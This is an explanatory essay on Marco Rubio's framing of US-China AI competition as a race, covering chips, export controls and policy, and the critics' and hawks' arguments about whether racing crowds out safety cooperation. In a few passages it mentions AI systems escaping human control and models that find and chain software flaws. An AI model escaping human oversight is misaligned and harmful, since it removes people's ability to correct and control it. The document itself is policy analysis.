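# Marco Rubio's framing of AI as a great-power race, and its critics

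## What Rubio has said and done about AI, chips and China

Marco Rubio became US Secretary of State in January 2025, after fourteen years as a senator for Florida. In May 2025 President Donald Trump also made him acting national security adviser, the official who coordinates foreign and defence policy from the White House, and he still held both posts in June 2026. He describes artificial intelligence and the advanced chips it runs on as a contest that the United States must win against China.

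This way of speaking, known as race framing, treats AI development as a contest between countries that one side wins and the other loses. Much of Washington shares it, and Rubio did not invent it. Critics argue that it makes the United States and China less able to cooperate on dangers that threaten both. Most of them criticize the framing in general and seldom name Rubio. A harsher criticism is that the framing is zero-sum, meaning that it counts every Chinese gain as an equal American loss. Parts of Rubio's record support this criticism, while other parts weaken it.

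### Why chips matter, and what export controls do

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To train one, a company runs many thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. The finished model needs the same sort of chip every time somebody uses it. A country short of chips therefore has trouble both building strong models and running them for many users at once.

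The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC's factories depend on machines that very few firms can build. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography systems that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.

Export controls are rules that forbid or license the sale of certain goods abroad. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them. Withholding the chips slows Chinese AI companies now, while withholding the tools slows the Chinese factories that would otherwise fill the gap some years later. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes American technology as currently driving China's AI development, and tighter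 controls as a way to cut it off. The controls also reduce American firms' sales and give Chinese firms a reason to design their own chips.

### The Senate years and the confirmation hearing

As a senator, Rubio wrote more about Chinese industry in general than about AI. In February 2019, as chairman of the Senate's small business committee, he published a report on "Made in China 2025", Beijing's plan to lead the world in ten advanced sectors, one of which included chips. He argued that the United States needed its own industrial policy in response. In September 2024 he published a second report on the plan, *The World China Made*.

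Rubio was stricter on particular companies and bills than many of his colleagues, and at times stricter than Trump. In 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. The ban nearly closed the company, and Trump agreed to lift it in return for a fine and a change of management. Rubio attacked the deal and backed a Senate attempt to restore the penalties, but the attempt failed in the final negotiations with the House. In 2022 he criticised Apple for considering memory chips from the Chinese manufacturer YMTC. That summer he voted against the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside about $52 billion to subsidise American chipmaking, arguing that it did too little to keep the benefits from reaching China. In 2023 he joined lawmakers of both parties who wanted to limit American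 work with China on RISC-V, a chip design standard that anyone may use.

China sanctioned Rubio in 2020 for criticizing its human rights record. By then he was a China hawk, someone who thinks the United States should confront or constrain China's power, including its access to technology.

He took the same line at his confirmation hearing on 15 January 2025, telling the Foreign Relations Committee that China's rulers had "lied, cheated, hacked, and stolen" their way to superpower status "at our expense". He called China the most dangerous near-peer adversary the United States had ever faced, and warned that Americans could come to depend on Beijing's permission for much of what they need in daily life. This testimony is the closest thing in his record to a zero-sum account of China's rise, but his complaint was about how China had risen. He said that the United States had let China into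 the world trading order and that China had taken the benefits and ignored the obligations. One can accuse China of cheating in this way and still believe that honest trade would have left both countries better off.

### The AI Action Plan

The administration set out its AI policy on 23 July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Rubio was one of its three named authors, along with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and David Sacks, then his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Rubio took part as national security adviser rather than as secretary of state. The three men end their signed introduction by calling the race "America's to win" and the plan a "roadmap to victory". In a statement on the day of the plan's release, carried by the trade publication MeriTalk,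 Rubio said, "Winning the AI Race is non-negotiable," and added that America must remain "the dominant force in artificial intelligence" for the sake of its prosperity and security.

The plan covers more than its title suggests. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in a public database of AI laws and policies, begins with deregulation, directing federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding. It later acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. To address this, it calls for a government research programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), ways to keep AI systems under control, and ways to make them harder to trick. It also includes work on testing models, with meetings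 at least twice a year where federal agencies and researchers share what they have learned.

The plan is about winning, but it includes a programme of safety research, which it justifies on competitive grounds. It says that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake", and that the country that understands its models will get more out of them. It treats China as a rival throughout. It calls for federal evaluators to test Chinese frontier models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and for intelligence agencies to monitor foreign AI projects. Its foreign policy section covers selling American AI to allies, closing gaps in export controls and countering Chinese influence in international standards bodies. It does not propose talks with Beijing about shared dangers. The plan is therefore good evidence that race framing leaves no room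 for cooperation with China, but its safety research programme makes it poor evidence that such framing leaves no room for safety.

### The Blackwell dispute

Nvidia wanted permission to sell China the B30A, an AI chip from its newest generation, Blackwell, with roughly half the computing power of the top model. Trump had said publicly that he might discuss Blackwell with China's president, Xi Jinping, when they met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. After the meeting he said the subject had not come up.

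The *Wall Street Journal* reported a few days later that Trump's senior advisers had talked him out of it. According to the paper, Rubio told the president that the sales would endanger national security by strengthening China's AI data centres, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also opposed them. The report relied on unnamed officials, and Rubio did not make the argument in public at the time, but it is consistent with what he had said about chips for years and what he said afterwards.

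The victory, if it was one, covered only the newest generation of chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip from the generation before Blackwell. Rubio now had to speak for a looser policy than the one he had defended as a senator.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 Rubio's State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative with partner countries to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. The name is a play on *Pax Romana*, with silicon replacing Rome. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, ran it. Early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and India joined in February 2026.

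The partners want to keep any one supplier from cutting off the others. An AI data centre needs refined minerals, chipmaking tools, memory chips, electrical equipment and power, and no single country makes all of them. China refines most of the world's rare earths. The partners agreed to look for weak points together and to invest in alternatives. This cooperation benefits every member, but it is also a form of competition with China, because the danger they want to insure against comes largely from there.

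The competitive side became more visible in August 2026, when a State Department letter reportedly pressed countries to choose a side. If the report is right, the department was asking for a choice that many of its partners have tried to avoid, because they trade with China while relying on American technology or protection. The letter would then be the most zero-sum act in Rubio's record, since each country that picks one camp is lost to the other. It is weaker evidence of Rubio's thinking than his own words are, because departments send many letters that a secretary does not write.

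In November 2026, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

### Beijing and the Senate, May and June 2026

Rubio and the chief executive of Nvidia accompanied Trump to Beijing in May 2026 for a summit with Xi. On 14 May the NBC anchor Tom Llamas asked Rubio whether AI chips should be sold to China. In the transcript reposted as NBC News Clone's *Read the full transcript* (2026), Rubio said the president had decided that "certain chips can be sold", and it was up to the Chinese whether to accept them. But he said the United States should keep whatever gave it an advantage, and it would be "dumb" to sell that to anyone, least of all to a country that could take it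 apart, copy it and leap ahead.

A rule against selling cutting-edge chips is simple in principle but hard to apply. It rules out the newest chips and permits older ones, yet older chips bought in large numbers can also train models. Rubio did not say which chips count as cutting-edge, so almost any sale could comply with the rule as long as Nvidia has a better chip in the United States.

He also told Llamas why he sounded different from the senator whom Beijing had punished. He was now the country's chief diplomat, he said, and "I execute on the president's foreign policy". His statements in office, including his defense of chip sales, may therefore reflect the president's policy rather than his own views.

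On 2 June Rubio appeared before the Foreign Relations Committee, on which he had once sat. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked whether export controls on chipmaking equipment were critical to America's technological advantage over China, and Rubio agreed that they were. He called the United States a global leader in AI but said "that lead is not irreversible" and would be a real challenge to keep (Ramirez Uribe, 2026, *Rubio says AI advancements could 'destabilize societies all over the world'*, PBS). He wanted the country to lead on both the technology and the standards that will govern its use. At the same hearing Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, pressed him on sales of advanced technology to China and on concessions over Taiwan (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2026, *This wasn't just predictable. It was predicted*).

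"We are here to win," Rubio wrote in his prepared text for that day, *Statement before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* (2026), "to win for our country, for our people, and for our interests." He was talking about the State Department as a whole. The statement is mostly about Latin America, foreign aid and the budget, and it mentions neither AI nor China. Rubio talks about winning in foreign policy generally, so when he uses the word about AI, he may be expressing less of a theory about AI than his critics suppose.

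### Is the framing zero-sum?

In debates on AI policy, "the lead" means how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, usually measured in months. If Chinese models come a month closer, the American lead shrinks by a month, so anyone who makes the lead the goal has chosen a zero-sum goal. They need not see everything else between the two countries as zero-sum, and Rubio plainly does not.

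On the eve of the Beijing summit, Rubio told Sean Hannity of Fox News that the United States was "not trying to constrain China", but that China's rise "cannot come at our fall". Fox News' *Marco Rubio* (2026) also reports his complaint that much of China's technological progress came from stolen or copied American work. His first claim is difficult to believe, because export controls on chips and chipmaking machines exist to constrain China, and he was defending them to Ricketts three weeks later. His second claim implies that the contest is not strictly zero-sum, since the warning only makes sense if China could rise without an American fall.

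In the same interview he called China both America's top geopolitical challenge and "the most important relationship for us to manage", words also reported in Bernama's *Rubio Calls China 'Most Important' US Relationship To Manage* (2026). He went further to Llamas, saying that the two countries could solve virtually any problem in the world by working together. Some of this is what diplomats say on a state visit, but he made a similar point at home in June. When the committee's chairman asked him about relations with China, he answered that the two governments "have to speak" and that it was "not a choice", according to Rev's transcript, *State Department Senate Budget Hearing*.

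Rubio's warning about jobs fits the idea of a race even less well. Ricketts had asked about chipmaking equipment, inviting him to talk about beating China. Rubio agreed with him, then turned without prompting to what AI would do to office workers. He said some jobs would go and the political pressure that followed "could destabilize societies all over the world". Ramirez Uribe reports that he compared the change to industrialisation and automation. This danger comes from the technology itself, so an American victory would not remove it. Rubio proposed no remedy beyond starting to think about the problem.

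At a press conference in Athens on 7 October 2026, a reporter asked Rubio about the government's responsibility to stop AI laboratories from building systems that could threaten humanity. Rubio replied that the administration had set up a task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would look at possible regulation and safeguards as well as economic and strategic benefits. He said the question was how to harness the good in the technology and "mitigate or prevent the dangers of it", according to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026). The headline overstates his commitment to regulation, since he said officials had to understand the benefits and drawbacks before deciding what part regulation should play.

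The body he was describing had no statutory authority, Stan reported in The Next Web (*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Trump had named Clayton and three other officials to lead it, and called it the Super Intelligence Force. It began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

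Rubio said in Athens that governments needed to cooperate on AI, and the partners he named were allies. That evening, in a speech in front of the Acropolis, he called for the "unapologetic pursuit of national power" (Gazis, 2026, *Rubio calls for "unapologetic pursuit of national power"*, CBS News). He seems to have felt no tension between the two statements, and there need not be one, because a government can fear what its own laboratories might build and still want them to stay ahead of everyone else's.

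On 10 November 2026, after a meeting of the G7 group of large advanced economies, reporters asked Rubio whether the United States and China had held serious talks on AI guardrails. Officials use this word for agreed limits or safety practices, but mostly don't specify what those would be. Rubio said there had been conversations at "a technical level", with nothing to announce. Asked whether the subject would come up at the next summit, he said, "It should be an issue that we raise", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). He added that each government would always act in its own interest, and that this would "often" put the United States in disagreement with China.

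The word "often", rather than "always", leaves room for an agreement on AI safety. Even if both governments act only in their own interest, they can still agree on measures against a danger that would hurt both. Rubio has never ruled out such an agreement, but he has not argued for it at length either, and on both occasions in the autumn he was answering a question someone else had raised.

### What stayed the same and what moved

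Rubio has held two positions throughout his time in office. The first is that the United States must keep its lead in AI. He said it should be the "dominant force" in July 2025 and "keep that dominance" in May 2026, and that June he said it must sustain a lead it could lose. The second is that the United States must never sell China cutting-edge technology. He reportedly gave that advice about Blackwell chips, and he took the same position publicly on NBC seven months later. He also complained about theft at his confirmation hearing and repeated the complaint to Hannity almost unchanged.

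Rubio's manner towards China changed when he became secretary of state. As a senator he had publicly fought Trump's deal over ZTE, but as secretary he reportedly argued against Blackwell sales in private and then stood by the president's decision to sell less advanced chips. He says his view of China's motives stayed the same. In Beijing he told Llamas that China was doing what he would do if he were a Chinese leader, and that he had always said so in the Senate.

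Events did more to shape Rubio's concern about AI itself. In 2025 he said little about the technology's dangers, though a plan he signed with two others included a research programme on them. In June 2026 he expressed worry about jobs, and by October his concern extended to superintelligence. He explained the change in Athens, saying that the technology was not new but that governments and the public had come to see it very differently.

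The president decides how far any of this can change policy. Nine days after Rubio said safeguards should be on the summit agenda, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to a Euronews headline (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

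## The argument that race framing crowds out safety cooperation

Few critics of race framing target Rubio directly. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Republican Senator Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Chuck Schumer, but not Rubio. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's April 2026 call to work with China on AI as a break with a bipartisan approach. The critics come closest to Rubio when they attack the AI Action Plan, which he signed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also names his under secretary, Jacob Helberg, among officials with ties to the technology industry.

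Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, part of the AI safety field, produced an early version of the argument in 2013 as a mathematical model. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) makes the argument on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from technology. Arms control specialists who make it are harder to find. The closest is David Edelman, an MIT researcher who called the arms race "an unhelpful frame" in *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast recorded at a United Nations conference on AI and security. Xiao makes the argument in *Beyond the AI Race*, writing from a Chinese institution, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Edelman and Xiao belong to the same unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, so their agreement is less surprising than it may seem. Beijing also stands to gain from Xiao's conclusion, because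 the race framing helps to justify American export controls.

Critics make four claims, each of which could be true even if the others were false. They say that treating AI as a race rewards speed over testing, makes sharing safety information politically risky, and provokes the rival country, and that companies and politicians use the race framing to defeat regulation at home.

### Speed over testing

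A developer that expects a rival to overtake it has less time to test its models. Critics usually have to infer that officials are trading safety for speed, but Arbel and Tokson's best evidence is a direct statement from Hegseth, who ordered the military to build AI into a range of its systems. He said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend.

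The stakes are higher with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as capable people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that developers can build AGI faster if they ignore its safety, so a race shortens the time for alignment research and draws people and money away from it. They cite a warning that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind, much as some Americans during the Cold War would rather have died than lived under communism.

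The weak step in the argument is the move from a race between companies to a race between countries. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), says that the race to AGI that actually exists is mostly between American companies. If so, they would be in a hurry even if China had no AI industry. Arbel and Tokson answer that without a national race the companies would still compete, but would test more carefully, if only to avoid liability. That is plausible, but they don't demonstrate it.

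### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this first claim mathematically. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

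A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, meaning how much it minds the other side winning. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone else's capability and the leader is ahead by *D*, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. It would then win, with a chance of about *s* − *D* that its AI worked safely, so undercutting is worth about *s* − *D* to it. If it holds back, the leader wins and the rival can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The rival gains nothing by undercutting as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without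 giving the rival a reason to undercut it is therefore *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises safety to 0.4 and cuts the chance of disaster to 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 while leaving enmity at 1 has the same effect.

Critics of race framing want enmity (*e*) to be lower, and China hawks want the lead (*D*) to be larger. Either change would raise safety in the model, because safety depends only on the ratio of *D* to *e*. But a policy that widens the lead could also raise enmity enough to cancel the gain. If enmity starts at 0.5 and the lead at 0.2, and chip controls double both, safety stays at 0.4. Race framing contributes to enmity. Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI, and a government that believes this has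 an *e* close to 1.

Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities makes a disaster more likely. Their formulas can be applied to two teams with full enmity, whose capabilities may fall anywhere on a range as wide as the safety scale. The chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and 67% when both teams know both. With five teams, the second figure rises to 83%. This is a problem for anyone who wants rivals to be open about their progress, but it isn't an argument against sharing ways to make AI safe.

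These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure *D* or *e* in the real world. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out differences in enmity between teams, uncertainty about safety levels, and how a race unfolds over time. Their model also has a finish line, no leaks from the leader to the rival, and no inspectors. Because *D* is the gap between the two most capable teams, a wider American lead over China does not improve safety in the model if both of those teams are American companies.

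### The price of sharing safety information

Xiao argues that once officials describe AI as a race, anyone who proposes working with the other side seems to be giving away an advantage, so even talks about shared risks become politically sensitive.

Sanders found this out in April 2026, when he held a forum on the dangers of AI with two Chinese experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance. The Washington Times drew attention to Tsinghua's place in China's technology ecosystem, and the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) suggested that Beijing was working through Sanders. Yet two years earlier Brakel had listed Xue among the Chinese figures warning against reckless AI development, and an American senator who wants to strengthen the cautious side in Beijing has to meet people like him.

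Race framing also makes things harder for Chinese advocates of caution. Transformer reports that the American researcher Samm Sacks was at a meeting in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant pointed to its opening words, about a race for "global dominance", and said they made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This remark is the most direct evidence against a document that bears Rubio's name, but it is a single comment, reported second hand.

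It is hard to tell how much the race framing hinders safety cooperation and how much distrust would hinder it anyway. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) states in its headline that each country sees the other as the problem. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists both the race and fundamental differences in what the two governments want from AI rules as obstacles. Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, told Edelman that the Biden administration's one AI dialogue with Beijing was "shambolic" because the diplomats had not agreed on an agenda beforehand. Better preparation might have fixed that without anyone changing how they talked about AI.

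The Cold War also counts against the strongest form of the claim. Rendall and colleagues reasonably draw hope about AI from the United States' decision to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Each side was better off if the other's weapons did not go off by mistake. The example also shows that two governments in an open arms race, with thousands of warheads between them, could still share safety technology. Race framing probably makes such sharing harder without ruling it out.

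### Provoking the rival

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened, leaving both less safe. Arbel and Tokson argue that race talk "manufactures" such a dilemma rather than just describing one. Each government sees the other's spending as aggressive and spends more in reply, and each round is then taken as proof that the race was real.

The missile gap is the best-known precedent. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. Kennedy's administration nevertheless continued with a large missile programme, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own forces later in the decade, so the mistaken fear of a gap helped bring about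 an arms competition.

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes a similar loop around DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled Washington in January 2025. Schumer repeated the phrase "Sputnik moment" in the Senate. DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia's H800, a chip weakened to comply with American export rules, and both governments took this as a reason to carry on. A House committee treated it as evidence that the controls leaked, which became a reason to tighten them. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, argued that the controls had failed and that sanctions would only push Chinese firms to innovate on their own.

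Some critics fear that race framing could lead to conflict. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about preventive war, because both countries have nuclear weapons and most leaders would regard a rival's AI programme as harmless until very late. Xiao worries more about accidents. If an AI system fails in a way that resembles a cyberattack, two governments that expect the worst of each other may have little time to find out whether it was an attack.

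Critics seldom separate the effect of the word "race" from the effect of the policies that come with it. Xinhua was complaining about export controls. If Rubio and everyone else in Washington stopped talking about winning but kept the controls, Beijing would have nearly as much reason to feel threatened. The missile gap is also an imperfect parallel. Satellites could count missiles and settle the question, but AI, as Rendall and colleagues point out, "escapes easy counting", and no photograph can show how dangerous a model is.

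### What China is aiming for

Critics also argue that the race is partly imaginary because China is pursuing something else. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction". Transformer's article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, sets out most of the evidence. China's main national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI across the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 refers only to exploring paths to general AI. The state has not pooled the country's chips for one large effort, which it would probably need to do to build AGI at scale. Private investment has also been smaller than in the US. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion at a time when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

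But China's government announced in 2017 that it meant to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and that plan first set off much of the American alarm. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* argues that AGI matters less in China, but notes that Xi has urged the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Xinhua celebrated DeepSeek's R1 model as having put China in front. The blogger thezvi observed in *The Week in AI Governance* that China's AI action plan avoids the language of a race but calls for faster development everywhere, which is "not obviously better".

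A shortage of chips may also partly explain China's restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on ever-larger models when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. A hawk could reasonably reply that the export controls are working, and that China's aims would grow with its supply of chips. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea of a secret Chinese crash programme for superintelligence, but it does not show that China is content to come second. Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously behaving as if it were racing, "at any rate in public".

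### Race talk against regulation

The effects of race framing are most visible in American domestic politics. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. The sacrifice makes sense only if a lead gained through deregulation lasts, rules slow innovation considerably, and the extra speed adds more to national security than the lost oversight takes away. Abiri rejects all three assumptions.

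The critics' strongest argument is that a lead in AI would not last. By Abiri's figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that permanently gave up its rules would have gained an advantage of only a few months. Their argument against the assumption that rules are costly is weaker, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to regulating AI.

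Opponents of AI safety rules have used the race argument against them. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to make companies safety-test their most powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". David Sacks, Rubio's co-author on the Action Plan, was still making the argument in June 2026, after leaving the White House. Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that Sacks said the United States could lose a lead of six to nine months through overregulation.

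Opponents of AI regulation cite the race with China, but critics of the race framing have not shown how many votes this argument changes. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws also invoked China, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. Companies that dislike regulation would presumably have opposed these rules whatever China was doing, though the race gives them a patriotic reason to offer.

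Critics also accuse companies of promoting the race because they profit from it. Transformer recounts that Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned Congress about Chinese spending, and Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a widely read essay urging America to beat China to AGI, then started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

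The pattern is suggestive, but the companies do not all want the same thing. Nvidia says America wins by selling chips abroad, while Anthropic says it wins by withholding them. Each has commercial reasons for its view, though a company can profit from a warning that is true. In May 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed a global system of AI governance that could include China, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Industry was also not the only source of the race framing. Transformer discloses that concern about catastrophic risks led its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), to pay for research centres that shaped Biden's chip controls. Some of the people who worried most about AI safety thus helped to build the race policy that other safety advocates now blame.

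### The stag hunt

The philosophers Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, propose a different picture, based on Rousseau's stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best by hunting the stag if he expects the other to do so, and by going after a rabbit if he doesn't. Babic and Wong think AI is like this, with the stag standing for the mistakes the two countries could prevent together and the commercial gains they could share.

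The more a rabbit is worth, the more a hunter must trust the other hunter before choosing the stag. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 3, a rabbit is worth 1, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Waiting is then the better choice if the other hunter is more than one-third likely to join. If the rabbit is worth 2, that likelihood must be more than two-thirds. Similarly, a government that expects to gain a great deal from going it alone needs much more confidence in its rival before it cooperates. Race framing raises that expected gain and lowers that confidence.

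Babic and Wong treat the AI race as a stag hunt because one person's use of a model does not stop anyone else from using it. That is true of a chatbot but much less true of military advantage, where the point is to be ahead. A government that would rather race even if it were certain that the other would hold back is not in a stag hunt, and more trust would not change its choice. The disagreement with hawks is therefore about how much each outcome is worth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, tries to settle this with a table of outcomes in which the value of not racing rises from 3 to 5 once cooperation is available. But they chose those numbers themselves, and a hawk would choose different ones.

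Even governments that want to cooperate have to trust each other. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that either country could promise to share its best model but hand over an inferior one and keep the better one secret. They also doubt that arms control can serve as a model for AI. A treaty such as New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lets both sides spend the savings on something useful, whereas a country that gives up advanced AI gives up medicines and economic growth along with the weapons. They propose a single laboratory, jointly owned and better than any other, so that neither country could fall behind.

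In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the dangerous parts of atomic technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union would not accept inspection until the United States gave up the bomb, which the United States refused to do before inspection was in place. Rendall and colleagues expect a joint AI project to meet some of the same obstacles.

Edelman thinks talks can begin without trust, because both governments fear what terrorists or criminals might do with AI. Xiao proposes modest steps: exchanges on how to test models, exercises for officials to practise responding to a failed system, and a way for the two sides to contact each other when neither knows what caused an incident. A government that tried one of these and found the other side unwilling would lose very little.

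## How hawks reply, and where Rubio stands among them

Most China hawks do not accept that they are framing anything. Senator Ricketts began his questions to Rubio in June 2026 by saying that Communist China was trying to win the AI race. He said that a world in which it was dominant in AI would be "very bad for the United States and for the entire world". He also promoted this line in his office's *Ricketts on Combatting Communist China in the AI Race* (2026). Rubio answered that on the broader point about AI "we share your view", according to Rev's transcript.

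### A rivalry with or without the word

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the fullest statement of the hawks' case, *2028* (2026), during the Beijing summit in May. The company says that both governments already describe themselves as competing, and that Beijing was putting large sums of state money into chips years before Washington imposed export controls. If that is right, China would be doing much the same whatever American politicians called the competition.

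This is a good but incomplete answer to the claim that race talk provokes China. A security dilemma requires an existing rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies before anyone imagined a missile gap, and belief in that gap still made things worse.

Hawks also concede part of this point. Anthropic warns that the word "race" can create a "false impression that there is a finish line", though it still uses the word. In June 2026 Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks spoke of an "indefinite race", according to *JUST IN* (2026), from Banks' office. Since a country can lead an endless contest but not win it, the AI Action Plan's "roadmap to victory" is an odd promise, and Rubio's later talk of a lead that must be sustained is closer to what the hawks mean.

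### Which danger is worse

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026 that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported that Bessent ranked this risk above safety and job losses. Three weeks earlier, Rubio had warned that lost jobs could destabilize societies. *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that, two days after Bessent spoke, Mast called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest, and Banks called it "a moral race".

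Anthropic gives reasons that the comic-book version leaves out. It argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and that those people can refuse, tire or change sides. AI could do much of that work instead. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. It also says that whoever first builds a model that can find and combine software flaws gets to use it first. Its own Mythos Preview could find and combine such flaws in April 2026.

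Critics say that racing rewards speed over testing. In reply, hawks accept that haste carries some risk but argue that coming second carries more. Comparing these risks properly requires knowing the probability and size of each disaster, and nobody has measured either. An American system that escaped human control would also harm Americans, so the argument cannot justify unlimited haste.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the other side of the comparison in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world, and notes that people once made the opposite mistake about the internet, expecting it to spread democracy. He also doubts that a lead in models turns quickly into military power. Anthropic says a government could field a new capability in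 weeks, but Ding's research on earlier general-purpose technologies found that armies took decades to absorb electricity, which mattered mostly in communications, transport and logistics.

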